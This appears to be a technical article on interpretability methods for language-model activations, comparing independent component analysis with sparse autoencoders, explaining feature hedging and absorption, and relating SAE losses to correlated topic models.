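A component can also have an accurate label even if it combines two features. The label "Arrest, Conviction" on one GPT-2 Small component would be equally accurate whether the network represents both concepts with a single feature for criminal justice or has two features that ICA combined because they often occur together.

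The annotators classified 54 of the 150 components as responding mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Liu and Han measured how much context a component needs by keeping only the last token of the preceding text, then the last two, and so on up to 11, until the component again ranked among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This may explain why they also tend to be more readable, since a component that responds to a single word is easy to label from a few examples.

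Other components track a topic across a sentence. In a sentence about visiting a bank, a financial component in GPT-2 Small became active at "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

### Two benchmark tests

Liu and Han also compared ICA with publicly available SAEs on two tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE evaluations.

#### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures whether a few components are enough to recognise a concept, such as world news. The test averages each component's strength over each article, finds the k components whose averages differ most between world news and other articles, and trains a simple classifier on those k alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new articles. Because ICA strengths can be negative, Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative half that the classifier could use separately.

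Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, a low-compute alternative that builds its set of directions by adding activations that the existing set reconstructs poorly. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also outperformed smaller SAEs, so having fewer components to choose among does not fully explain its good results.

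Methods that nearly tie on this test could still differ in how well they recover features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those features. Sparse probing scores tracked true quality reasonably well but levelled off early. With 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin tested only SAEs, but ICA scores could level off in the same way.

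#### Targeted probe perturbation

The second test measures whether removing a few components affects one concept but not others. It trains a classifier for each class, such as world news or sport. It then zeroes the N components most relevant to one class, rebuilds the activation, and runs all the classifiers again. The score is high if the classifier for that class gets much worse and the others hardly change.

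ICA did better than the public SAEs at small and medium N, but at larger N the SAEs caught up and in some cases overtook it. Liu and Han's project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* (2026), attributes this to ICA's small number of components. ICA yields at most 768 components per layer in GPT-2 Small, or 1,536 halves, so removing 500 halves takes out about a third of them, and the damage spreads to other classes.

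The same difference in size may help ICA at small N. When a few hundred components account for the whole activation, each carries more of it than a typical latent in an SAE with tens of thousands. Removing ten components may therefore be a larger intervention than removing ten latents. Liu and Han did not include smaller SAEs in this test, so their results do not separate the effect of size from that of better directions.

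They also warn against judging a method by this test alone, citing Chanin's audit. For SAEs trained on artificial data, Chanin found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the score at N = 10 and how closely the latents matched the true directions. The score correlated negatively (−0.69) with how accurately the latents activated, so SAEs whose latents activated at the right times tended to score worse.

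The test is also noisy when N is small. Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds. At N = 50, the average score was 0.094, and two single-run scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. ICA's advantage is at small and medium N, where the test is weakest, and Chanin recommends not using the test at all. Sparse probing and the human audit are better evidence for ICA.

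No independent replication or critique of ICA Lens had come to light by early December 2026.

### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

ICA components and SAE latents are both non-Gaussian. Liu and Han found that projections of activations onto random directions were close to Gaussian, while projections onto SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis and those onto ICA directions had the highest. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its high kurtosis is expected. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training rewards sparse reconstruction and does not measure kurtosis.

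To compare individual directions, Liu and Han found the closest SAE direction for each ICA component. They measured closeness by the absolute cosine of the angle, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most components had a moderate match. Among the audited components, these were the lowest, middle and highest values:

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
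| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, so the middle value for GPT-2 Small is well above chance. Still, a cosine of 0.44 means an angle of 64 degrees, and even the best match in the table is 41 degrees away.

Activity on real text showed a similar pattern. For each of these nine components, Liu and Han found the token on which it was strongest and checked whether the nearest SAE latent was also active there. The latent was active for all the components with the middle and highest matches and inactive for all those with the lowest.

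Either method could be responsible for a poor match between an ICA component and its nearest SAE latent. ICA may have distorted the direction of a correlated feature, or the SAE may have merged that feature with another. An ICA component may also correspond to several SAE latents together, which a search for the single nearest latent would miss. In the sentence about the bank, most of the strongest SAE latents peaked at one token or a short span, while several ICA components varied more smoothly across related words.

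### No more components than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small and 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. If a network uses superposition, it has more features than dimensions, so ICA must leave some out or merge them, however well it converges. ICA returns even fewer components for layers that pass only after the third repair.

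Superposition also makes the strengths less accurate, because features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. An SAE's cut-off can remove small amounts of interference, but ICA has no cut-off.

Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a first look at a layer, not as a replacement for SAEs. Its main advantage is that it needs much less data. They used one million activations per layer, while Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, used between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each SAE. They suggest versions of ICA that allow more components than dimensions as future work, but did not test any.

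### Independent, or only non-Gaussian?

The results show that activations contain non-Gaussian directions and that people can often say what those directions respond to, but not that the underlying features are independent. Liu and Han's reason for using ICA does not require independence. They expect a meaningful direction to respond strongly in a few contexts and weakly elsewhere, which makes its distribution non-Gaussian whether or not it is related to other directions. They do not report how dependent their components are on one another.

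Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence between ICA components of word embeddings. For pairs of components, each with variance 1, they calculated the average of y₁²y₂², which also revealed the dependence in the earlier circle example. This average is 1 when the components are independent.

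| Themes of the two components | Average of y₁²y₂² |
|---|---|
| DNA and acids | 2.32 |
| Dishes and beer | 1.93 |
| Dishes and statesmen or astronomers | 0.99 |

Whitening makes all of these pairs uncorrelated, yet the related pairs are clearly dependent. Some words score strongly on both components of a related pair. For the DNA and acids components, one such word is "ribose", a sugar found in RNA. The link between meaning and dependence also holds more widely. When Oyama and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether a component was closer in meaning to its most dependent partner or to a component with little dependence on it, the model chose the most dependent partner 69% of the time and the other 27%.

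This is evidence against the embeddings being a mixture of independent sources. If they were an exact linear mixture of 300 independent, non-Gaussian sources, a successful ICA fit on enough data would give an average close to 1 for every pair. The sources may depend on one another, or there may be more than 300 of them, so that several components contain parts of the same source. FastICA may also have missed the best rotation.

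The same measurement on Liu and Han's components would need careful interpretation, because row normalisation itself creates some dependence. It places every activation at distance 1 from the origin. With a full set of 768 components, knowing 767 of the values therefore leaves at most two possibilities for the last. Components that take more than two values cannot all be independent under this constraint, although the effect on any one pair may be tiny in so many dimensions.

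If related features are positively correlated, the whitening problem described earlier applies to language models too, and the human audit would not detect it. If a component for dishes turned negative whenever the text mentioned only beer, an annotator who looked at its strongest examples would still label it "dishes", but the component's strength would measure the feature poorly. Liu and Han did not test ICA on data with known, correlated features, so the size of this error is unknown.

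## Why do sparse autoencoders mix up correlated features?

SAEs mix correlated features even though they do not whiten their data and so do not force their latents to be uncorrelated. Researchers have described two main forms of this mixing. In hedging, one latent carries parts of several features because the SAE has too few latents. In absorption, the latent for a specific feature also represents part of a more general feature, and the general feature's latent does not activate on inputs where the specific latent does. Adding latents reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

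Writing the SAE loss as a probabilistic model helps to explain this, because the model contains two separate independence assumptions.

### The model behind the loss

The loss of a basic SAE follows from assuming independent sources and Gaussian noise, as explained in the discussion of brain imaging. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so the matching prior gives each strength fᵢ an exponential distribution, with density β exp(−βfᵢ) for fᵢ ≥ 0. This prior leads to the L1 penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), where λ = 2σ²β and σ² is the noise variance.

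If feature A never occurs without feature B, a realistic prior would add little penalty for B once A is active. The L1 term still penalizes B in full because it treats the latents as independent.

The other assumption is that the noise does not depend on the latents. The noise covers everything the latents leave out, including any feature without a latent, so this assumption fails too if an omitted feature tends to occur with a represented one.

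The exponential prior also describes sparse features poorly, even when they are independent. An exponential variable is never exactly zero, but most features are off for most tokens. The L1 penalty produces exact zeros only because the SAE is trained to output the single most probable set of latents. So some failures of the L1 penalty may be unrelated to correlation.

Quoc Le and co-authors connected ICA to this kind of loss in 2011. Their version, ICA with a reconstruction cost, replaces the requirement that directions be perpendicular in the whitened space with a penalty on the error of rebuilding x as WᵀWx. This allows more components than dimensions and makes the method closely resemble an SAE whose encoder and decoder share their weights. As in ICA, the loss also penalises the size of each output in Wx separately, which assumes that the outputs are independent.

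### A derivation from topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach the same loss from latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model. In that model each document has its own topic proportions, and each word comes from one topic drawn according to those proportions. Girrbach and Akata replace the words with small vectors that add up to an activation:

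1. Draw the topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of proportions that sum to 1.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution.
3. For each contribution, choose a topic according to θ, then draw a direction close to that topic's direction and a strength from a Gamma distribution.
4. Add up the contributions and some Gaussian noise.

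They then assume that there are very many contributions, each very small, that all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction, and that the topics' total strengths are independent given θ. Under these assumptions, the total strength across all topics, s, follows a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β, where κ is the expected number of contributions multiplied by the shape parameter of each contribution's strength.

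Girrbach and Akata write the latents as f = sθ, where s is the sum of the latents and θ is their proportions, and look for the most probable s and θ. If κ = 1 and all proportions are equally likely in advance, the penalty reduces to βs, which is the L1 penalty.

The result depends on estimating s and θ instead of the latents themselves. A most probable value is the peak of a density, and the peak can move when we describe the same quantities with different variables. With K latents, the volume of latent space in which the total lies near s grows in proportion to sᴷ⁻¹, so a given amount of probability spreads more thinly at larger totals. In terms of the latents, the same prior gives the penalty

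βs + (K − 1) log s.

The extra term falls without limit as the total strength s approaches zero, so the most probable setting has every latent at zero, whatever the activation. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, halving s lowers this term by about 11,000.

The latents are also not independent under this prior. They all tend to be large when s is large, and any two have a correlation of (K − 1)/(3K − 1), which is about 1/3 when K is large. They are independent only if κ equals K, in which case the logarithmic terms cancel and the L1 penalty is correct for the latents themselves. Setting κ to 1 also conflicts with an earlier step, which replaces each topic's actual share of the strength with its proportion in θ. Girrbach and Akata justify that replacement by taking κ to be large.

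The L1 loss therefore exactly matches the simpler model with independent exponential latents. Neither model can represent one pair of topics occurring together more often than other pairs, since both give every pair the same correlation. Girrbach and Akata also derive the loss of Top-k SAEs by replacing the first assumption with a limit on the number of active topics, but they still assume that topics are independent.

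The comparison with topic models is still useful in practice. Girrbach and Akata estimated a word distribution for each latent, grouped the latents into topics, and obtained more coherent topics than strong baselines did on text and image datasets. They also conclude that latents are better understood as themes than as controls for steering a model. This conclusion does not follow from the derivation, which concerns the loss and not how the network uses the directions.

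### Hedging: one latent for two features

In a simple example, a child feature, such as "dog", occurs only with its parent feature, such as "animal". The parent is on alone for 30% of tokens, both are on for 10%, and neither is on for the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when it is on, and their directions are perpendicular. The SAE has a single latent that uses the same unit vector w to encode and decode, so it reconstructs an activation x as (w·x)w.

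Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for this case in *Feature Hedging* and found that the best latent lies between the two features. We can also solve it exactly. The average squared length of an activation is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and the average error is 0.5 − wᵀMw, where

M = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]].

The diagonal entries of M show how often each feature is on, and the off-diagonal entries show how often both are on. The error is smallest when w is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, 0.430. PCA finds its first direction the same way, except that it centres the data first. The solution is w = 0.957 × parent + 0.290 × child, which is proportional to the parent plus 0.30 of the child.

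| Input | Share of tokens | Error if the latent is the parent | Error if the latent is the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent makes a small error on every token with the parent alone, but it more than halves the large error on tokens with both. Because the loss squares the errors, mixing lowers the loss overall. The L1 penalty does little to prevent this, because the latent's average strength rises only from 0.400 to 0.412. With the penalty weight of 0.1 that Chanin and colleagues tried, that rise adds about 0.001 to the loss, while the drop in squared error reduces it by 0.030.

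#### Positive, negative and no correlation

Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs on pairs of features that were related in different ways. In every pair, the first feature was on for 25% of inputs. These SAEs had a decoder offset, which can account for the average level of a feature that has no latent.

A formula predicts most of the results. If the latent is active exactly when the first feature is on, the second feature's weight in the decoder column that minimises the error equals the probability that the second feature is on when the first is on, minus the probability that it is on when the first is off. This difference is zero only if the two features are independent.

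| Second feature | On when the first is on | On when the first is off | Predicted amount | Amount in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Child of the first | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter as much as the first |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive with a weak penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative, however strong the penalty |

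A strong sparsity penalty helps only with ordinary positive correlation, where mixing a second feature into a latent makes the latent fire when that feature occurs alone, which increases the penalty. Mixing adds little to the penalty in the other two cases, because a child feature never occurs without its parent and a negative component does not make the latent fire more often.

As a control, Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents and repeated the cases with positive and negative correlation. The SAE recovered both features perfectly, even with the weak penalty. Mixing arose in this setting when a correlated feature had no latent and became part of the noise, so correlation alone was not enough to cause it.

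#### Hedging in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a language model by testing one of its consequences. If old latents contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, adding latents for those features should remove those parts from the old latents.

Researchers trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, then continued training two copies of each for another 250 million, one with 64 new latents and one without. They measured how far the old decoder columns in the two copies differed along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They called the average result the hedging degree.

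The team tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The degree of hedging was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. The choice of layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest strengths across a batch of activations, hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages some positive mixing.

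The team added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to respond to style sheets (CSS) in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. This is the kind of parent-child relationship in the toy example.

The trend with width is harder to interpret because adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest SAE by half and the widest by 0.1%, and the measure detects only hedging that involves the features the new latents pick up. A latent in a wide SAE could contain small parts of thousands of other missing features without affecting the score much. The random directions are also a weak baseline, because further training moves old latents mainly along directions common in the activations, and the new latents lie along such directions too. Some of the measured overlap may therefore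 have nothing to do with hedging. The experiment gives good evidence that hedging occurs in language-model SAEs, but it doesn't reliably show how much remains at each width.

### Absorption: when a specific latent silences a general one

If the SAE in the parent and child example has two latents, it can reconstruct every activation perfectly in at least two ways. In the correct solution, one latent represents the parent and the other the child. In the absorbed solution, one latent has the parent's direction but fires only when the child is absent, and the other has the direction of parent plus child and fires when both are present.

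This is the ambiguity from the opening section, which non-negative strengths cannot resolve when one source occurs only with another. Reconstruction error cannot separate the two solutions either, so the penalty decides:

- Correct solution: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5
- Absorbed solution: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.414 = 0.441

Any L1 penalty, however weak, therefore favours the absorbed solution. The same example separates the effects of the penalty from those of having too few latents:

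| | No penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | Parent plus 0.30 child | Almost the same mixture |
| Two latents | Correct and absorbed solutions tie | Absorbed solution |

A better prior could remove the reason for absorption by penalizing the parent feature less when the child is already active. It could do little about the mixture in the top row, which appears even without a penalty.

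Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this result in *A is for Absorption*. They show that the penalty falls steadily as solutions move from no absorption to full absorption, while reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof lets the absorbed column grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction in the penalty, but the calculation above shows that the penalty still falls when the columns have length 1.

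The team also trained SAEs on four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. SAEs that limit the number of active latents also showed absorption, since using one latent for two features allows another latent to be active within the limit.

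Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In one test, the parent was present in 95% of the child's occurrences. The parent's latent had strength 1.00 when the parent was on alone and 0.67 when both features were on. This is partial absorption, because the parent's latent weakens but does not switch off. Absorption causes errors when the child occurs alone, which limits how far it goes. In the two-latent control for hedging, the second feature occurred without the first more often than with it, and no absorption appeared.

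#### The word "short"

In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no missed tokens and no false alarms. But it did not fire on "short", and a latent that responds to forms of that word fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction a trained classifier used to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main S latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

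To find out whether the model used this information, the team asked it for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they took the S direction out of that latent, zeroing the latent made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the latent had absorbed a feature the model used, and not just that the main latent had an imperfect label.

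A researcher who looked only at the S latent's strongest examples would not notice the gap. If a latent that seemed to detect deception had a similar gap, it could miss particular kinds of deception.

#### How often absorption happens

"A is for Absorption" measures absorption using first-letter tasks for all 26 letters. For each letter, the paper identifies the latent or small group of latents that best detects it, then the tokens that the trained classifier recognises but all of those latents miss. It counts a token as absorbed if some other latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's, and removing that latent affects the model's answer much more than removing any other. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the classifier recognises correctly.

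The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

These rates probably understate the problem, because the measure counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. A revised measure in *SAEBench* (2025) also detects partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. However, first letters form an unusually clear hierarchy, since every token has exactly one, so the rates may not apply to concepts with less definite boundaries.

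Wider SAEs have more absorption but less hedging, so no single width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### Too few latents active at once

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still hedge, mixing correlated features in its latents, if too few latents can be active at once. The number active is usually measured by L0, the average number of active latents per token. Many researchers treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction error.

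In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with five latents on activations built from five features, with two features on at a time on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features correctly. They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and resumed training from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. This component was negative when the correlations were −0.4, and there was no mixing when they were zero.

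In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were on at a time. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, but the SAE's average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. Comparing SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, as many papers do, would therefore have favoured the SAE with the wrong latents. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

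The starting L0 also mattered. An SAE whose L0 started too high and gradually decreased to 11 found the correct features, while one whose L0 started too low kept many incorrect latents.

#### A gap in the theory

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Suppose that latent i is active and feature j is present, but the limit on active latents excludes feature j's own latent. Adding a small amount of feature j to latent i then changes the error at the rate

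−2 × P × (average of mᵢmⱼ),

where P is the probability of this situation and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features when it occurs. The rate is negative, so a little mixing always lowers the error.

The proof explains positive mixing but not the other results. Taken literally, it implies positive mixing for any two features that are ever in this situation, including independent and negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that negative correlation reverses the sign of the average, but both strengths are positive, so their product is also positive.

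The difference probably arises because the trained SAEs had an offset, which the proof leaves out. As in the single-latent experiments, an offset can supply the average level of whatever the SAE omits, leaving only the part that varies with the active latent to be mixed in. The size and sign of that part depend on the correlation.

#### What is the right L0 for a language model?

Mixing a shared feature into many latents makes their directions more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns. In their toy models, this average was lowest at the correct L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, their method gave an L0 of about 200 to 250, whereas most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If this is right, hedging affects most public SAEs even where they have enough latents.

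SAEs also performed best on sparse probing across more than 100 tasks when their L0 was near the suggested level. Chanin later found this version of sparse probing the most reliable of the SAEBench measures he audited, though it was less reliable for ranking very similar SAEs. The probing results are therefore stronger evidence that an L0 of 10 is too low than that an L0 of 200 is better than 150.

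The absorption study suggests a lower L0. Its first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the best value differed between letters. There may be no single correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that, at an L0 of 750, some latents fired too often and others not often enough.

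### Simple cues and complex behaviour

The penalty can also discard information even when the SAE has exactly the right directions and enough latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies an activation with two parts that occur together. One is a simple cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction. The other is a complex behaviour, such as reasoning, which varies across many perpendicular directions.

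For perpendicular directions, minimising the squared error plus the L1 penalty reduces the size of each strength by λ/2, and sets any that were smaller than that to zero. The cue loses little because it is large in a single direction. The behaviour may be just as large in total, but its strength in each direction is small, so the penalty can remove nearly all of it.

Suppose both parts have a size of 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue then keeps a strength of 0.9. If the behaviour varies across 100 directions, a bound that Ma and colleagues prove implies that at most 48% of its average squared size remains. With 900 directions, at most 0.3% remains.

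This loss comes from the shape of the prior, which fits a few large strengths better than many small ones. It differs from hedging and absorption because no latent takes over another feature's direction, and it would occur even if the cue and the behaviour were independent. Correlation matters afterwards, when a researcher looks for latents that are active during reasoning and finds the one for "wait".

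Ma and colleagues found this pattern in real SAEs. They selected the latents that best distinguished reasoning text from other text, then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the selected latents responded. None of the latents they examined passed all the tests for tracking reasoning itself. The results fit the theory but do not confirm it, because selecting latents this way would tend to find word detectors even if the SAE also had latents for reasoning.

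### Tests with known features

Toy models with a handful of features can isolate one cause, but they may not resemble a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. To correlate the features, they draw correlated Gaussian variables, one per feature, and turn on each feature whose variable exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature is on, so they can change the correlations without changing the frequencies. About two-thirds of the features also belong to hierarchies, in which a child can be on only if its parent is.

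Five types of SAE, trained with an L0 between 15 and 45, failed to perfectly recover the features from activations in which an average of 34 features were on. They failed even though these activations are sums of feature directions, as SAEs assume. An SAE that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on a real network.

The standard version of the test combines several possible causes of error, so it does not show which matters most. Its recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so they must omit some features. The hierarchies also make absorption more likely, and the feature directions overlap. Researchers can change each of these properties separately, and could then measure how much of the error remains when there are enough latents or no correlations.

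Another possible cause is the simple encoder, which Nelson and colleagues suspected of missing solutions that a full search would find. The test included Matching Pursuit SAEs, which search more carefully by choosing latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained. These SAEs reconstructed the activations well but were worse at recovering the features, because they used chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error. At least in this form, a better search reduced the loss without making the latents more accurate.

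## How did topic models learn to represent correlated topics?

The standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), has a prior that treats topics as nearly independent, which is much the same weakness that a basic SAE has. In the 2000s, researchers replaced this prior with ones that can represent correlated topics. The new models predicted unseen text better and could use more topics. But one of them, the correlated topic model (CTM), was harder to fit than LDA, and people in a well-known experiment found its topics less coherent.

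### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, describe LDA as a recipe for generating a document. Each topic is a list of word probabilities that the whole collection shares. The recipe has three steps:

1. Choose the number of words.
2. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each word, pick a topic at random according to θ, then pick a word at random from that topic's list.

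Given only the documents, a computer looks for a set of topics and each document's topic proportions that make the observed words likely. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles and then analysed a new article about the Hearst Foundation's gifts to New York arts institutions. Four topics accounted for most of its words.

The Dirichlet density is proportional to

θ₁^(α₁−1) × θ₂^(α₂−1) × … × θ_K^(α_K−1),

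where K is the number of topics and the parameters α control how common each topic is and how evenly documents divide among topics. There is a simple way to draw from this distribution. For each topic, draw a positive number gᵢ from its own Gamma distribution, independently of the others, and then divide by the total:

θᵢ = gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K).

The topics affect one another only through the division that makes their proportions sum to 1. If one topic takes a larger share, less remains for the rest, so every pair of proportions is negatively correlated, whatever the choice of α. For K equally common topics, the correlation is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three topics and about −0.01 for 100.

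Topics in real documents are often correlated. For example, Blei and Lafferty (2007) point out in *A Correlated Topic Model of Science* that an article about genetics is more likely to also be about disease than about X-ray astronomy.

LDA can still find both topics in a long article that contains plenty of words from each, because the evidence outweighs the prior. The prior matters more when there are few words, and it may also affect which topics LDA learns. Li and McCallum (2006) argue in *Pachinko Allocation* that LDA tends not to learn very specific topics because it allows any set of topics to combine, and many combinations of specific topics would make no sense. A broad topic that covers several related subjects avoids those combinations but doesn't separate the subjects.

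### The correlated topic model

Blei and Lafferty's CTM changes only the second step of the recipe. It draws a list of scores η, one per topic, from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The softmax function then turns the scores into proportions:

θᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + … + exp(η_K)).

The resulting distribution over proportions is called the logistic normal. Statisticians had already used it to model measured proportions, such as the mineral content of rocks. Each off-diagonal entry of Σ sets the covariance between two topics' scores.

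Suppose there are three topics: genetics, disease and X-ray astronomy. Each score has mean 0 and variance 1, the scores for genetics and disease have a correlation of 0.8, and the astronomy score is independent of both. If the first few words of an article tell us that its genetics score is 1.5, we should expect a disease score of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and an astronomy score of 0. With three independent scores, we would expect 0 for both of the other topics. Applying the softmax to the expected scores gives these proportions:

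| Scores | Genetics | Disease | X-ray astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Independent | 69% | 15% | 15% |

Under the correlated prior, words about genetics also count as evidence for the disease topic. Across many documents, the proportions of the genetics and disease topics have a correlation of about 0.2, compared with −0.5 when the scores are independent.

Different values of Σ can generate the same documents, because adding the same number to all of a document's scores leaves its topic proportions unchanged, as Blei and Lafferty note. For example, suppose three scores are independent and each has variance 1. If we draw another random number with variance 1 for each document and add it to all three scores, every pair of scores will have a correlation of 0.5, but the model will still generate the same documents. *Probable convexity and its application to Correlated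 Topic Models* (Than and Ho, 2013) avoids this ambiguity by fixing one topic's score at zero. The other scores then measure each topic relative to that one, so their correlations depend on which topic we fix.

Than and Ho also describe the independent factor topic model, a variant of the CTM that uses the idea behind ICA. In this model, the average scores for a document are As + μ, where the sources s are independent and the mixing matrix A makes the topics correlated.

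### Fitting the model without conjugacy

The Dirichlet is popular partly because it is easy to update. Suppose a document has three possible topics, the prior has α = (1, 1, 1), and we know that seven of the document's ten words came from the first topic and three from the second. The updated distribution is another Dirichlet, with parameters (1 + 7, 1 + 3, 1 + 0) = (8, 4, 1). A prior that keeps its form when updated is called conjugate.

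In practice we do not know which topic each word came from, so even LDA needs an approximation. Blei and colleagues alternate between two simple updates until the results settle:

φₙᵢ ∝ βᵢ(wₙ) exp(Ψ(γᵢ))

γᵢ = αᵢ + φ₁ᵢ + φ₂ᵢ + … + φ_Nᵢ

Here φₙᵢ is the estimated probability that word n came from topic i, and βᵢ(wₙ) is the probability of that word in topic i. The γᵢ are the parameters of the updated Dirichlet, and Ψ is the digamma function, which behaves like a logarithm for large values. The second line is the same addition as before, but with expected counts instead of known ones.

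The logistic normal is not conjugate, because multiplying a Gaussian density by softmax probabilities does not give another Gaussian, and the resulting integral has no closed-form solution. Gibbs sampling, a common way to fit LDA by repeated random draws, also relies on conjugacy. Blei and Lafferty judged the alternative sampling methods too slow for large collections.

Blei and Lafferty used variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the true distribution of the unknowns. For each document, the simpler distribution has an independent Gaussian for each score, with mean λᵢ and variance νᵢ², and a list of topic probabilities for each word. The algorithm maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the document. One term in this bound, the average of log(exp(η₁) + … + exp(η_K)), has no exact formula, so they replaced it with a simpler expression,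 which loosens the bound.

The word probabilities still have a simple update, φₙᵢ ∝ exp(λᵢ)βᵢ(wₙ), but λ and ν require numerical optimisation for every document. After each pass through the collection, the algorithm re-estimates the topics, sets μ to the average of λ, and sets Σ to the average over documents of

(λ − μ)(λ − μ)ᵀ + diag(ν²).

The algorithm learns correlations from how the Gaussians' means vary from one document to the next. The Gaussians' independence doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only the remaining uncertainty about one document's scores. On the next pass, the covariance matrix Σ pulls each document's scores towards combinations that are common in the collection.

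Later work found that this algorithm fitted the model poorly. Wang and Blei (2012), in *Variational Inference in Nonconjugate Models*, compared it with a method that finds the most probable scores and fits a Gaussian around them. The newer method predicted unseen text better on articles from the Associated Press and the New York Times. The original algorithm also took more than five times as long, even though it was written in a faster programming language, and its bound changed erratically as the number of topics grew.

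Than and Ho simplified the problem further by estimating only the most probable set of proportions for each document. Their method was usually 60 to 170 times faster than the original and reached a similar likelihood. Much of the computation the CTM first required was therefore due to its original fitting algorithm rather than to modeling correlations.

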